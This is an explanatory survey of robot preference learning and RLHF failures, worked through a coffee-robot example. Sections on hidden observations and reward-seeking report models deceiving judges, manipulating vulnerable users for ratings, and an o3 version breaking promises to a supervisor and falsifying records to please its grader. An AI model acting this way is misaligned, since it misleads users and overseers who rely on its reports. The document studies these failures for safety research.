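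New comparisons correct overrated behaviour better than underrated behaviour. The policy produces more of what the reward model overrates, so judges soon see it and can mark it down. But the policy stops producing what the reward model underrates, so that behaviour disappears from the comparisons. For example, if the coffee robot always keeps left, judges never see it take the right-hand route and can't tell it that this route is fine too.

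### What the judge can't see

People judge a robot by what they see, and they may not see everything it did. In an early experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, judges watched flat images of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the judges and the object, because they couldn't distinguish this from a real grasp.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this kind of failure mathematically. In their model, the judge sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and makes noisily rational choices based on how good each trip probably was. If the system assumes that the judge saw everything, it learns a reward for how good trips look, and then trains the policy to look good. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which the resulting policy can be worse than a reference policy:

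- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy looks better to the judge than the reference policy does, and the judge overestimates it by more on average.
- *Overjustification*: the judge underestimates the policy by less on average, but the policy is actually worse, because it gives something up to make a good impression.

Suppose the camera can't see the part of the desk that route A crosses. With w at 4, route A scores −2.2 if the laptop is there and −1 if it isn't. Route B is in full view and scores −1.4. A judge who thinks there is a 20% chance that the laptop is in the hidden area will value route A at −1.24 and prefer it to B. If the laptop is in fact there, the robot learns to carry coffee over it out of sight, and the judge overestimates each trip by 0.96 points. This is deceptive inflation, even though the robot has no intent to deceive.

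Now suppose somebody has put the laptop away, but a more suspicious judge thinks there is a 50% chance that it's still there. Route A is worth −1, but the judge values it at −1.6. In an example of overjustification, the robot learns to take route B, which is worth 0.4 points less than route A, because the judge can see that route.

Lang and colleagues proved that when chance plays no part in what the judge sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look it. The proof uses the fact that how good a policy looks, minus how good it is, equals the judge's average overestimation of it minus the average underestimation. This difference is larger for the better-looking policy, because that policy looks better and is worse. The judge must therefore overestimate it more, which is deceptive inflation,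 or underestimate it less, which is overjustification.

The theorem extends to DPO, and explicit preference weights can go wrong for the same reason if the robot learns them from the same answers. With β at 1, the judge who puts the chance of a hidden laptop at 20% picks route A 54% of the time. If the robot assumes that the judge could see the laptop, it infers w = 0.8 from these answers. This is below 4/3, so the robot will carry coffee over laptops even when they are in plain view. If the robot knows about the blind spot and the judge's belief, it infers w = 4 from the same answers. If it gets the belief slightly wrong and uses 25%, it infers w = 3.2, which is still high enough for it to go around laptops. An explicit weight has one advantage here, because someone might read the 0.8 and question whether people really care so little about their laptops.

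Lang and colleagues tested this repair in four toy settings in which an assistant installs software and the judge sees only a log. Depending on the setting, the assistant could hide error messages or fill the log with unnecessary detail. Standard training didn't find the best behaviour in any of them. Training with a correct model of the judge's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant kept hiding errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant hides error messages, so no number of answers from the judge can show how much the judge minds them being hidden. The coffee calculation avoids this problem because w is its only unknown.

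Writing down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events is also unrealistic. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modeling beliefs about features instead. A trajectory's true value is again a weighted sum of its features, but the judge's feedback applies the weights to the features the judge believes are present. If a judge praises the robot hand because they mistakenly believe it has grasped the ball, the system should credit the praise to grasping. Lang and Forré prove conditions under which this is enough to recover the true values. They suggest using large pretrained models to supply the features, since nobody has a list of the features people think in. Their work is theoretical, so the idea still needs a practical test.

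Lang and colleagues assume that the system can influence what the judge observes only by changing the world. A chatbot can also do so by talking to the judge. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on simulated user feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get positive ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, so a check on typical users would miss the problem. A better model of what the judge could see would not help here, because the policy gets its rewards by changing the judge's mind.

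### Misreading an honest answer

Even if people see everything and answer honestly, the system may use a wrong model of how they choose. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that they compare the summed reward of two clips. They may instead compare *regret*, how far each clip falls short of the best the robot could have done from the same starting point. Casper and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues (2022) on this question when discussing wrong assumptions about human choice.

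The difference matters because clips are cut from longer trips and often begin in different situations. Suppose that in clip X the cup starts above the laptop and leaves by the shortest way, which takes 0.2 metres. In clip Y it starts above bare desk and makes a 0.4-metre loop back to where it began. With w at 4, the rewards add up to −1 in X and −0.4 in Y, so a person who compares sums prefers Y. A person who compares regret prefers X, because the robot took the best path from where it started, while the whole loop in Y was unnecessary.

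If people judge by regret but the system assumes they compare sums, it will take their preference for X as evidence that −0.2 − 0.2w is greater than −0.4, and therefore that w is less than 1. With such a low weight, the robot carries the coffee over the laptop. These people gave the right answer, but the system inferred that they cared much less about the laptop than they did. Contrastive preference learning can make the opposite mistake. It in effect assumes regret, so if people compare sums and choose Y, it will train the robot to make pointless loops.

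Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that, without further assumptions, people's answers can't reveal both what they want and how they choose. It is more practical to use comparisons in which the assumption about how people choose matters less. If two trips begin in the same situation and run to the end of the task, the best achievable result is the same for both, so summed reward and regret rank them in the same order. Routes A and B have this property. Nayak and colleagues likewise showed people pairs of drives with the same start, goal and obstacles. However, whole trips take longer to watch than clips of one or two seconds.

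Other errors occur because a comparison doesn't show how strongly someone prefers an option. In an example from Casper and colleagues, judges always value one action at 1. They value another at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when they overlook its benefit. The second action has an average value of 4, but it loses 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model ranks it lower.

Random mistakes in feedback do more damage than one would expect. Tien and colleagues simulated judges who answer with exactly the randomness that the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, and who mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs. Reward models trained on these answers were at least as accurate on test comparisons as those trained on perfect answers, but they led to far worse policies. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to a worse policy than another with 98.5%. High accuracy on held-out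 comparisons is therefore poor evidence that a reward model is safe to optimise, and engineers have to check what the trained robot does.

### Policies that follow the grader

A policy can learn the wrong goal even if the reward was correct in every training situation. In a well-known example, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. This is the same kind of mistake as "keep left", but it is in the policy, so inspecting the reward would not reveal it.

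*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this problem that is harder to detect. It defines a *reward-seeking* model as one that represents the process that scores it and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes that process rewards. As long as the process rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves just like one that follows their intentions.

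To tell them apart, the researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3 language model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred the opposite, while in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. The researchers then measured how much more often the copies used each style when the grader, rather than users, supposedly preferred it. They also tested other pairs of authorities, including the company's leadership and a fictional EU law.

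Across 14 programming tests, later versions of the models sided more with the grader on average, though the increase was uncertain on some tests. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two other authorities, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

The researchers also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then giving it a programming task that it could finish only with that tool. When the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, the late version broke its promise in 87% of runs. When they said the reverse, it broke its promise in 9%. An early version broke its promise in 40% and 24% of runs, respectively. A test that involved falsifying records showed a similar pattern.

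These results all come from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The method needed a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results, and the extra training may have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. To check the method, they applied it to a model that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one measure of programming style, that model shifted by 86 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 points for the unmodified model. This supports the method but doesn't show how common reward-seeking is in other models.

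This applies only indirectly to robots. The grader in the invented documents was software that scores code, but the researchers' definition also covers reward models trained on human judgements. A robot policy that ignores its instructions and picks its target from the scene is also unlikely to reason about a grader. The concern applies more to robots whose actions depend on a language model that plans in words.

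Putting the coin in different places during training is a good remedy for the coin problem. This may not work for reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the grader will score well wherever the coin is. Højmark and colleagues suggest repeating their measurement during training, since a sudden rise might be a sign that the grader is rewarding something developers didn't intend. Developers would still have to find a way to remove the problem.

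### Which failures better engineering can fix

Casper and colleagues divided the problems of RLHF into "tractable" ones, which better methods could solve within RLHF, and "fundamental" ones, which would require a method that is no longer RLHF, though they note that the division is soft. They classify judges' limited view and reward models that generalise badly as tractable. The problems they consider fundamental include judges who can be misled, tasks too hard for people to evaluate, the exploitation of imperfect rewards, and policies that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward.

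Later work only partly supports the label "tractable". A second camera would remove the coffee robot's blind spot, but an assistant that works in the background may take thousands of steps, more than anyone can watch. Lang and colleagues' result is discouraging for such cases, because the feedback may not contain some information about people's preferences at all. Poor generalisation looks more fixable. Hwang and colleagues made large gains by adding a one-sentence reason to each comparison, though only in simulation and with reasons that were always true.

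The label "fundamental" has proved more accurate. Overoptimisation persisted when researchers removed the separate reward model, and Williams and Carroll found that even a small minority of susceptible judges was enough to make manipulation advantageous. A method with a fundamental problem can still be useful. The *Robometer* reward model is imperfect, but training on it made a real robot arm far more successful. On a short task with a visible outcome, people can stop the training when the robot starts to misbehave. They have much less protection when they can't see the harm or when it appears only after the robot has moved to a different home.

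Making the preferences explicit would address some of these failures but not others. A blind spot or a wrong theory of human choice distorts a readable weight as easily as a neural network. Explicit preferences would help with reward misidentification, because a robot whose reward has no feature for "left" can't learn to prefer the left. If the reward does have that feature, people can see its weight and set it to zero. However, somebody still has to choose the features in advance.

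## Named features with adjustable weights

The formula R(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ) scores a trajectory ξ using features Φ and preference weights θ, both of which people can read. The robot generates possible trajectories, scores each one and carries out the one with the highest score. If somebody changes a weight, the next plan uses the new value without retraining.

Suppose the coffee robot scores routes on just two features, extra time and laptops crossed. Route A takes no extra time but crosses one laptop, so its features are (0, 1). Route B goes around the laptop and takes one extra unit of time, so its features are (1, 0). With weights of −1 for time and −3 for laptops, A scores −3 and B scores −1, so the robot takes route B.

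### Working out the weights

Few people could say what their own weights are, so the robot usually has to infer them. Say a person guides the arm along route B, and the robot is considering two explanations:

| Explanation | Weights (time, laptop) | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of demonstrating B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only time matters | (−1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0.269 |
| The laptop matters too | (−1, −3) | −3 | −1 | 0.881 |

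The probabilities come from the noisily rational model with β = 1. If only time matters, the probability of B is exp(−1) / (exp(0) + exp(−1)) = 0.3679 / 1.3679 = 0.269. If the laptop matters too, it is exp(−1) / (exp(−3) + exp(−1)) = 0.3679 / 0.4177 = 0.881. If the robot started with equal probabilities for the two explanations, the probability of the laptop explanation after one trip along B is 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.269) = 0.766. A second trip along B would raise it to 0.915.

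The robot can choose its own route by averaging the weights over its belief. After one demonstration, the average laptop weight is −3 × 0.766, or about −2.3, so A is worth −2.3 and B is still worth −1.

One demonstration is this informative only because the robot has so little to learn. If the robot used a network that works from camera images, the same demonstration could also mean that the person was avoiding a shadow, so the robot would learn much less about laptops from it.

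### Preferences that a weighted sum can't express

Suppose a third route, C, clips the corner of the laptop and has the features (0.6, 0.6). Some people might like this compromise, but no combination of penalties on time and laptops will make the robot choose it. If both penalties are 1, A and B each lose one point and C loses 1.2. If the penalties differ, whichever of A and B avoids the larger one still beats C. In general, weighted sums can't select certain compromises even when no other option is better in every respect, as de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues note in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026).

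Weights can't enforce a strict priority. With a laptop weight of −3, the robot goes over the laptop whenever the detour would take more than three extra units of time. A weight of −30 only raises that threshold to thirty. Someone whose laptop holds the only copy of their thesis might not accept any amount of saved time in exchange for that risk. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that should stay off lawns. A long route can accumulate a much larger lawn penalty than a short one, so a weight that keeps the robot's priorities in order on one trip may fail on the next. On a fixed field of obstacles, a weighted sum did as well as a method that ranks the priorities, but only within a narrow range of weights.

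A fixed weight also ignores context. Passing close to a laptop is worse with a full cup than with an empty one, and Bobu observes that what people mean by "close" varies with the person and the situation. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) puts the context into the features instead of the weights. Its test cases vary how full a cup is, how heavy a block is and how sharp a utensil is. In the laptop example, the feature could be closeness to the laptop multiplied by how full the cup is. A fixed weight on that feature is then enough, though someone has to notice that fullness matters.

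### What the list leaves out

If the coffee robot's only feature is extra time, no weight can express the wish to protect the laptop, so the robot can only treat the demonstration as evidence about the time weight. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to time weights of −1 and 0. The probability of B is 0.269 under the first and 0.5 under the second, so after the demonstration the robot assigns probability 0.65 to the person not being in a hurry. It may therefore take extra time even at desks with no laptop.

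Repeated trips along B suggest that the robot is missing a feature. As long as extra time can't be a good thing, no weight on time makes B more than 50% likely, so choosing it again and again would be unlikely. Bobu's thesis turns this idea into a method in which the robot estimates how well its features can explain what the person does. Low confidence suggests that the robot lacks a feature, which people can then teach it directly.

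More data won't make up for a missing feature if the robot only adjusts the weights it already has. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a robot that tries to improve on a person's orders by inferring what the person wants. If the robot's model omits something the person cares about, the robot has some chance of acting suboptimally however long it observes them.

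Optimising an incomplete objective can also damage the things it leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so beyond some point the robot can't raise one without lowering another, and it keeps improving its objective for as long as it can.

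If this process converges, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. As long as an unmentioned attribute is above its minimum, the robot can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, so the process hasn't converged yet.

Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective because these are easier to measure. Suppose those two start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility first rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. The system continues until revenue and engagement reach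 7.07 and the other two fall to 0. The objective has then risen from 2 to 14.1, but utility has fallen to 14.1, lower than at the start.

The main theorem gives conditions under which utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the designers mention. Changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns or becomes steadily harder to increase. At least one unmentioned attribute must also be able to fall far enough.

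Carrying a single cup of coffee doesn't meet these conditions, since the trip takes seconds and the worst outcome is a ruined laptop. The conditions are more likely to hold for a household robot that spends months finding ways to finish the chores sooner, even if that means more noise, damaged floors or harm to anything else nobody mentioned. The theorem applies whether or not people can read the objective, so a neural reward model that misses something is no safer than a readable objective that does.

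Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold constant every attribute that its objective leaves out, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain for the person. This is difficult when nobody has a list of those attributes. The second is to revise the objective regularly so that it always includes the attributes that bring the most utility for the resources they use. In the recommendation example, these are revenue and engagement at the start, so the designers' objective was the right one until all four attributes reached 5. Frequent enough revisions guarantee that utility keeps rising until the most valuable attributes are equally worth having, provided the robot doesn't waste anything. If it might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe course is to switch it off immediately.

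Readable weights help people revise an objective, which they can't do sensibly without knowing what is in it. People also have to be watching when the objective stops being a good one.

### A written reward as evidence

An engineer who writes a reward has particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wants, rather than as the definition of it.

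Suppose an engineer tests the coffee robot on a desk without a laptop and writes a reward that only penalises time. On that desk, a laptop weight of 0 and one of −3 lead to exactly the same trips, so the engineer had no reason to think about which was right. The robot should conclude that short trips are good on desks like that one, and it should conclude nothing about laptops. Formally, the method assumes

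P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in the training environment)

This is noisily rational choice again, but the engineer is choosing among rewards instead of trips. Bayes' rule then gives a belief about the true reward. Because the calculation takes a lot of computation, one of the researchers' approximations works out what the written reward would make the robot do in the training environment, then treats that behaviour as if the engineer had demonstrated it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, notes that the true reward may also have a different form from the written one, so the engineer can write a simple reward.

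A robot that knows the laptop weight is uncertain may still cross the laptop. If it gives a weight of −3 a 20% chance and a weight of 0 an 80% chance, the average is −0.6, so route A still looks better than B, which is always worth −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst case. It draws a sample of plausible weights and picks the trajectory whose lowest value across the sample is highest. A could be worth as little as −3, so the robot chooses B and goes around the laptop.

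Worst-case planning can still choose the wrong route, though, if the candidate rewards lack a common reference point. Adding 3 points to both routes whenever the laptop matters leaves B the better route in that case, with A now worth 0 and B worth 2. But if only time matters, A is worth 0 and B is worth −1, so A now has the better worst case and the robot goes over the laptop. The researchers tried three reference points and got the best results by measuring every value relative to the robot's typical behaviour in the training environment. That behaviour crosses no laptops, so route A is again penalised for crossing one.

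They tested the method in a grid world where a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and prefers dirt paths to grass. The test maps also contained lava, which the designer had forgotten about. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava, but this happened much less often with the new method. In another test, two sensors always agreed during training, but some new cells looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A literal robot might head for these cells, while the new method led it to a target that both sensors recognised. The method is therefore one way to guard a handwritten reward against reward misidentification.

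When the designer had fitted the reward to raw sensor readings, the robot could avoid lava even without a feature for it. It did worse when the reward used a terrain classifier's output. A classifier transforms the readings non-linearly, so the method had to find a weighted sum of readings that matched the resulting behaviour and also estimate how uncertain that sum was. The experiments used small simulated worlds and simulated designers whose mistakes followed a simple pattern. The method also makes the robot avoid anything new, including things people want it to find. A robot that treats an unfamiliar newspaper like a laptop is safe but irritating, and it would do better to ask, or to let someone correct its list of features.

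### Correcting the list in plain language

Bobu's group at MIT, working with a researcher at New York University, built a system for making such corrections. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person watches the robot, types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", and a language model edits the features. The system, called FLEX, has three operations:

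- *Add*: the language model decides whether the current features can explain the correction. If they can't, it names a new feature and writes code to compute it.
- *Generalise*: it works out the intention behind the correction and widens any feature that is too narrow, for example from laptops to electronics.
- *Mask*: it goes through the features one by one and removes those that are irrelevant.

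FLEX then fits the weights to demonstrations, using the same inference as in the 0.766 example but over many possible weights. Choosing the features with language and weighting them with demonstrations is sensible because a sentence, unlike a demonstration, can name a laptop directly.

Nathan Dennler, one of the developers, says the generalising step works because language models are trained on many accounts of people ruining phones and computers with liquids, so they can connect liquids with damage to these devices without further instruction (Chu, 2026, *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands*).

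The researchers compared FLEX with ALGAE, which only adds features; MFE, which starts with a long list of features and only masks them; and a single prompt that asks the language model for a whole new list. They first used seven small navigation problems, one for each combination of the three operations. A normalised reward of 1 means the best possible route and 0 means the worst.

| Method | Needs adding | Needs generalising | Needs masking | Needs all three | Mean of all seven problems |
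| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| MFE | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Single prompt | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The researchers designed the problems around FLEX's own operations, so it isn't surprising that methods with only one of those operations did badly on problems that needed others. The single prompt is a fairer comparison because it could in principle make any edit. It was inconsistent, scoring 0.99 on a problem that needed both adding and masking but 0.64 on one that needed only adding. All the methods used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a current model might need less guidance.

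The individual operations also produce errors. In 105 separate trials of each, adding went wrong 8.6% of the time, generalising 5.7% and masking 3.8%. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six contains at least one.

In a longer test, a simulated arm carried coffee through five scenes, and the user could correct it in each. By the third scene, the robot had learned to avoid the laptop and ignore a wooden bowl. In the fourth, a phone lay partly over the laptop. The robot went around both, so the user saw nothing to correct. But the robot's features included only the laptop, so when the laptop was gone in the fifth scene, the robot no longer avoided the phone. FLEX generalised the feature to electronics only after the user complained about this.

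A person could have spotted this problem by reading the list of features in the fourth scene, but not just by watching the robot. This is probably the experiment's clearest practical argument for explicit features. In the user study, however, participants saw the robot's movements and a box for typing corrections on screen, but not the list.

Twelve people took part in that study, and each gave five corrections to each of three methods, FLEX, ALGAE and MFE. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on task performance, on understanding what they meant and on not changing things it should have left alone. Between FLEX and MFE, only the difference in understanding was significant. Participants worked towards preferences that the researchers had set, not their own.

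Participants watched the robot, corrected it and watched again entirely in simulation, because some rival methods made the arm move erratically. Afterwards, the researchers combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't test how people would correct a physical robot holding hot coffee.

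FLEX relies on common sense, so it handles widely shared preferences well and unusual ones badly. Someone who uses a dead phone as a coaster, for example, will have to correct its assumptions about phones. FLEX also can't use "Stay *even further* away from the laptop" to increase the weight on the laptop feature, because it treats language only as information about the features, not their weights.

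A language model can also identify which inputs a neural reward model should ignore. *Masked IRL* (2025) penalises the network for reacting to parts of the situation that the instruction makes irrelevant. In tests with preferences about the table, the laptop, the person and the angle of a mug, giving the network the instruction without this penalty wasn't enough, because it still picked up accidental correlations. The learned reward is harder to read than θ, but it doesn't have to be a weighted sum.

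### Policies that take the weights as an input

Planning from θ is practical when the robot can compare many trajectories before it moves. This is harder for a walking humanoid, which has to react many times a second. Engineers can instead train one policy that receives the weights along with its observations. *PCHC* (2026) does this for humanoid control. During training, it repeatedly draws new weights at random and rewards the policy according to them, so the policy learns a range of trade-offs. It keeps the rewards for essential parts of the task separate so that users can't trade them away. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) also steers a single humanoid policy by changing the weights at run time.

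The weights are still readable numbers, but changing them may not change the network's behavior as intended, just as many policies behave the same way when their written instructions change. De las Heras Molins and colleagues found that common measures of quality can miss this problem. These measures score the set of outcomes a policy produces, not whether each outcome matches the weights that produced it. Suppose a coffee robot chooses at random between routes A and B, whatever its weights are, and one route is best for people in a hurry and the other for people with laptops. The robot scores perfectly for range because it produces both routes, even though nobody can control which one it takes.

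They propose measuring *controllability*, the degree to which changing a weight changes the behaviour as intended. One way is to run the policy with many different weights and check whether a higher weight on an objective correlates with better results on it. For the coin-tossing robot, the correlation would be about zero. This gives engineers a way to compute the editing test for explicit representations, which any policy with adjustable weights ought to pass.

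### Axes that people name

Hand-written features work well for distances and times, but much less well for qualities such as "carefulness" or "hygiene", which few people could express in code. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (2022) showed that a network could learn to score named attributes of movement, such as its softness, from roughly 200 labelled clips. A user could then get the behaviour they wanted in about ten rounds of feedback, whereas the 2017 method of learning from overall preferences needed hundreds of comparisons.

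Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, developed this into a method for real robot arms. People watch two attempts and compare them on several *preference axes*, which are named dimensions such as speed or quality of placement. They can write the names themselves. A vision-language model learns to score an attempt on any axis, given the axis's name. For each pair of attempts, the loss is

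loss = −Σ ln σ(r(preferred attempt, axis) − r(other attempt, axis))

where the sum runs over the axes and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This is the Bradley–Terry loss, applied to each axis separately. Suppose a person prefers route A for speed and route B for care with electronics, while the model scores A one point higher on both. The loss is 0.313 for speed and 1.313 for care, or 1.626 in total, and training mainly corrects the score for care. A single overall comparison would have recorded only that B was better.

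The policy then learns to imitate all the attempts in the dataset, good and bad, with each attempt's scores written into the prompt. A score of 0 is average for the dataset, and 1 is one standard deviation above average. When the robot runs, its user writes the desired scores into the prompt, for example a high one for speed and a higher one for hygiene. The method is therefore a hybrid, because people can read and edit the feature names and target scores but can't see how the network arrives at a score.

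The researchers compared it with a policy trained in the same way on about as many overall comparisons, and with simple imitation of demonstrations and successful attempts:

| Task on a real arm | Freeform Preference Learning | Overall comparisons | Imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in the requested bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
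| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The average gain over the next best method is 38 percentage points. Each method had 20 rollouts, so the results for individual tasks are rough. The difference for toast, about 14 successes against 6, is unlikely to be luck, but the difference for shorts, 11 against 6, could be. The cube task also overstates the new method's advantage, because the other methods had no way to receive the choice of bowl and could only get it right about a third of the time. The gap is still large without that task, with averages of 73% and 40%.

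The toast task shows why separate axes help. One attempt might pick up the toast with the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. People find it hard to say which attempt is better overall, but easy to say which is cleaner and which plated the toast better. People wrote their own axes for this task, using 41 different labels across 295 pairs of attempts. Many labels were synonyms, and the policy used only five axes. In the other three tasks, the researchers set the axes beforehand, so most of the evidence is for comparing attempts on several axes, not for letting people invent the axes.

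One simulated task was to put two objects in the right containers in the right order without dropping them. Freeform Preference Learning succeeded in 84% of attempts (±9 points) and learning from overall comparisons in 79% (±6), a difference within the error bars. A third method, which averaged the multi-axis scores into a single number to train its policy by a different procedure, succeeded in only 18%. On this task, how the policy learned from its scores mattered far more than the number of axes.

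### Does the score measure what the name says?

A feature's readable name can be misleading, even when the code behind it is short. FLEX gives its language model an example function called "distance_to_book". At each step, the function measures how far the gripper has come horizontally inside a margin around the book, and it adds up these amounts. The result is zero outside the margin and rises as the gripper gets closer. Someone who saw a negative weight on "distance to book" would think the robot was staying close to books, when it was avoiding them. The function also ignores height, so a cup held just above the book scores the same as one held high over it.

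The function also averages over all matching objects. If the coffee robot's laptop feature worked this way and became a feature for electronics, crossing one of four devices on a desk would count as only a quarter of a crossing. With the old weights, route A would lose 0.75 points and beat route B. The feature's name doesn't reveal these quirks, but a person can find them by reading the code, which is an advantage over a neural network.

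A named feature may also fail to measure what people mean by the name. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who stated how much they cared about seven qualities of AI responses, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 responses. The study built a text measure for each quality. People who said they valued a quality didn't favour responses that scored higher on its measure. They did favour responses from models that other people had perceived as strong on it. The stated priorities were therefore meaningful, but the measures didn't capture what people meant by the words.

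Concrete requests were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. These were ratings of text, but the same probably holds for robots, because "keep the cup 30 centimetres from the laptop" leaves much less room for error than "be careful".

On this evidence, learning an axis from people's judgements, as Torne and colleagues do, is safer for abstract qualities than asking a programmer or a language model to define them. But each axis can suffer from reward misidentification. If all the careful attempts in the data are slow, a network can learn to score slowness instead of carefulness, and a person who raises the weight on "careful" will get a robot that moves slowly but still drops plates.

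We can check whether a score measures the quality it is named for by separating qualities that usually go together. Torne and colleagues did this for speed in one simulation, where the robot had to place a nut on one of two pegs. The demonstrations included fast and slow trips to the left peg but only slow trips to the right. If "speed" had meant "left peg", asking for a fast trip to the right should have failed. The policy succeeded every time and took about 253 time steps, compared with over 390 for policies trained on overall comparisons. This is good evidence that the speed score measured speed, at least in a simple simulation. Carefulness and hygiene still need a similar test on a real arm.

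## Robots that keep a belief about what a person wants

After one trip along route B, the coffee robot gave a probability of 0.766 to the explanation in which the laptop matters. So far it has used that probability only to average its weights, but it can also keep it and use it to decide whether it knows enough to act.

Suppose that before it sets off, the robot can ask whether the laptop matters, and the person answers correctly. The two routes have the same values as before.

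| Option | If the laptop matters (0.766) | If only time matters (0.234) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take route A | −3 | 0 | −2.298 |
| Take route B | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ask, then take the better route | −1 | 0 | −0.766, minus the cost of asking |

Asking is better than taking route B without asking if the penalty for the person's time and annoyance is less than 0.234 points. If the probability rises to 0.99, asking is worth −0.99 points before the penalty, so the penalty has to be less than 0.01 points.

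Asking the question helps most when the probability is one third. At that point the two routes have the same expected value, and an answer improves the result by 0.667 points on average. At one half, where the robot is least sure what the answer will be, the improvement is only 0.5. Decision theorists call this improvement the *value of information*. It depends on how the answer would change what the robot does, so it isn't the same as the robot's uncertainty.

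This kind of belief is an explicit preference representation. People can read the 0.766 and calculate the robot's choice from it. If they change it to 0.2, they can predict that a robot that cannot ask will take route A.

### The assistance game

In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows it at the start. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition that later work uses. The game consists of:

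- a set of situations s, with a rule for how actions lead from one to the next
- a set of actions for the person and another for the robot
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, such as preference weights
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_R the robot's
- a starting probability for each combination of s and θ, known to both players
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

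θ is drawn at random, and only the person sees it. At each step the person and the robot both act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ R. Because the shared reward depends on θ, the robot gains by learning θ and the person gains by teaching it to the robot, so designers don't have to add separate objectives for learning and teaching.

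The older approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from a person's behaviour, assuming that the person acts alone and more or less optimally. One flaw, which is easy to fix, is that the robot can adopt the person's goal as its own. If someone heads for the coffee machine every morning, the robot should learn to bring that person coffee, not to get coffee for itself. The other flaw is that acting efficiently is often a poor way to teach the robot.

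Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. At θ = 0.49, the person would score highest on their own turn by making two staples, worth 1.02, but the robot would then make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 points on their own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the optimal solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

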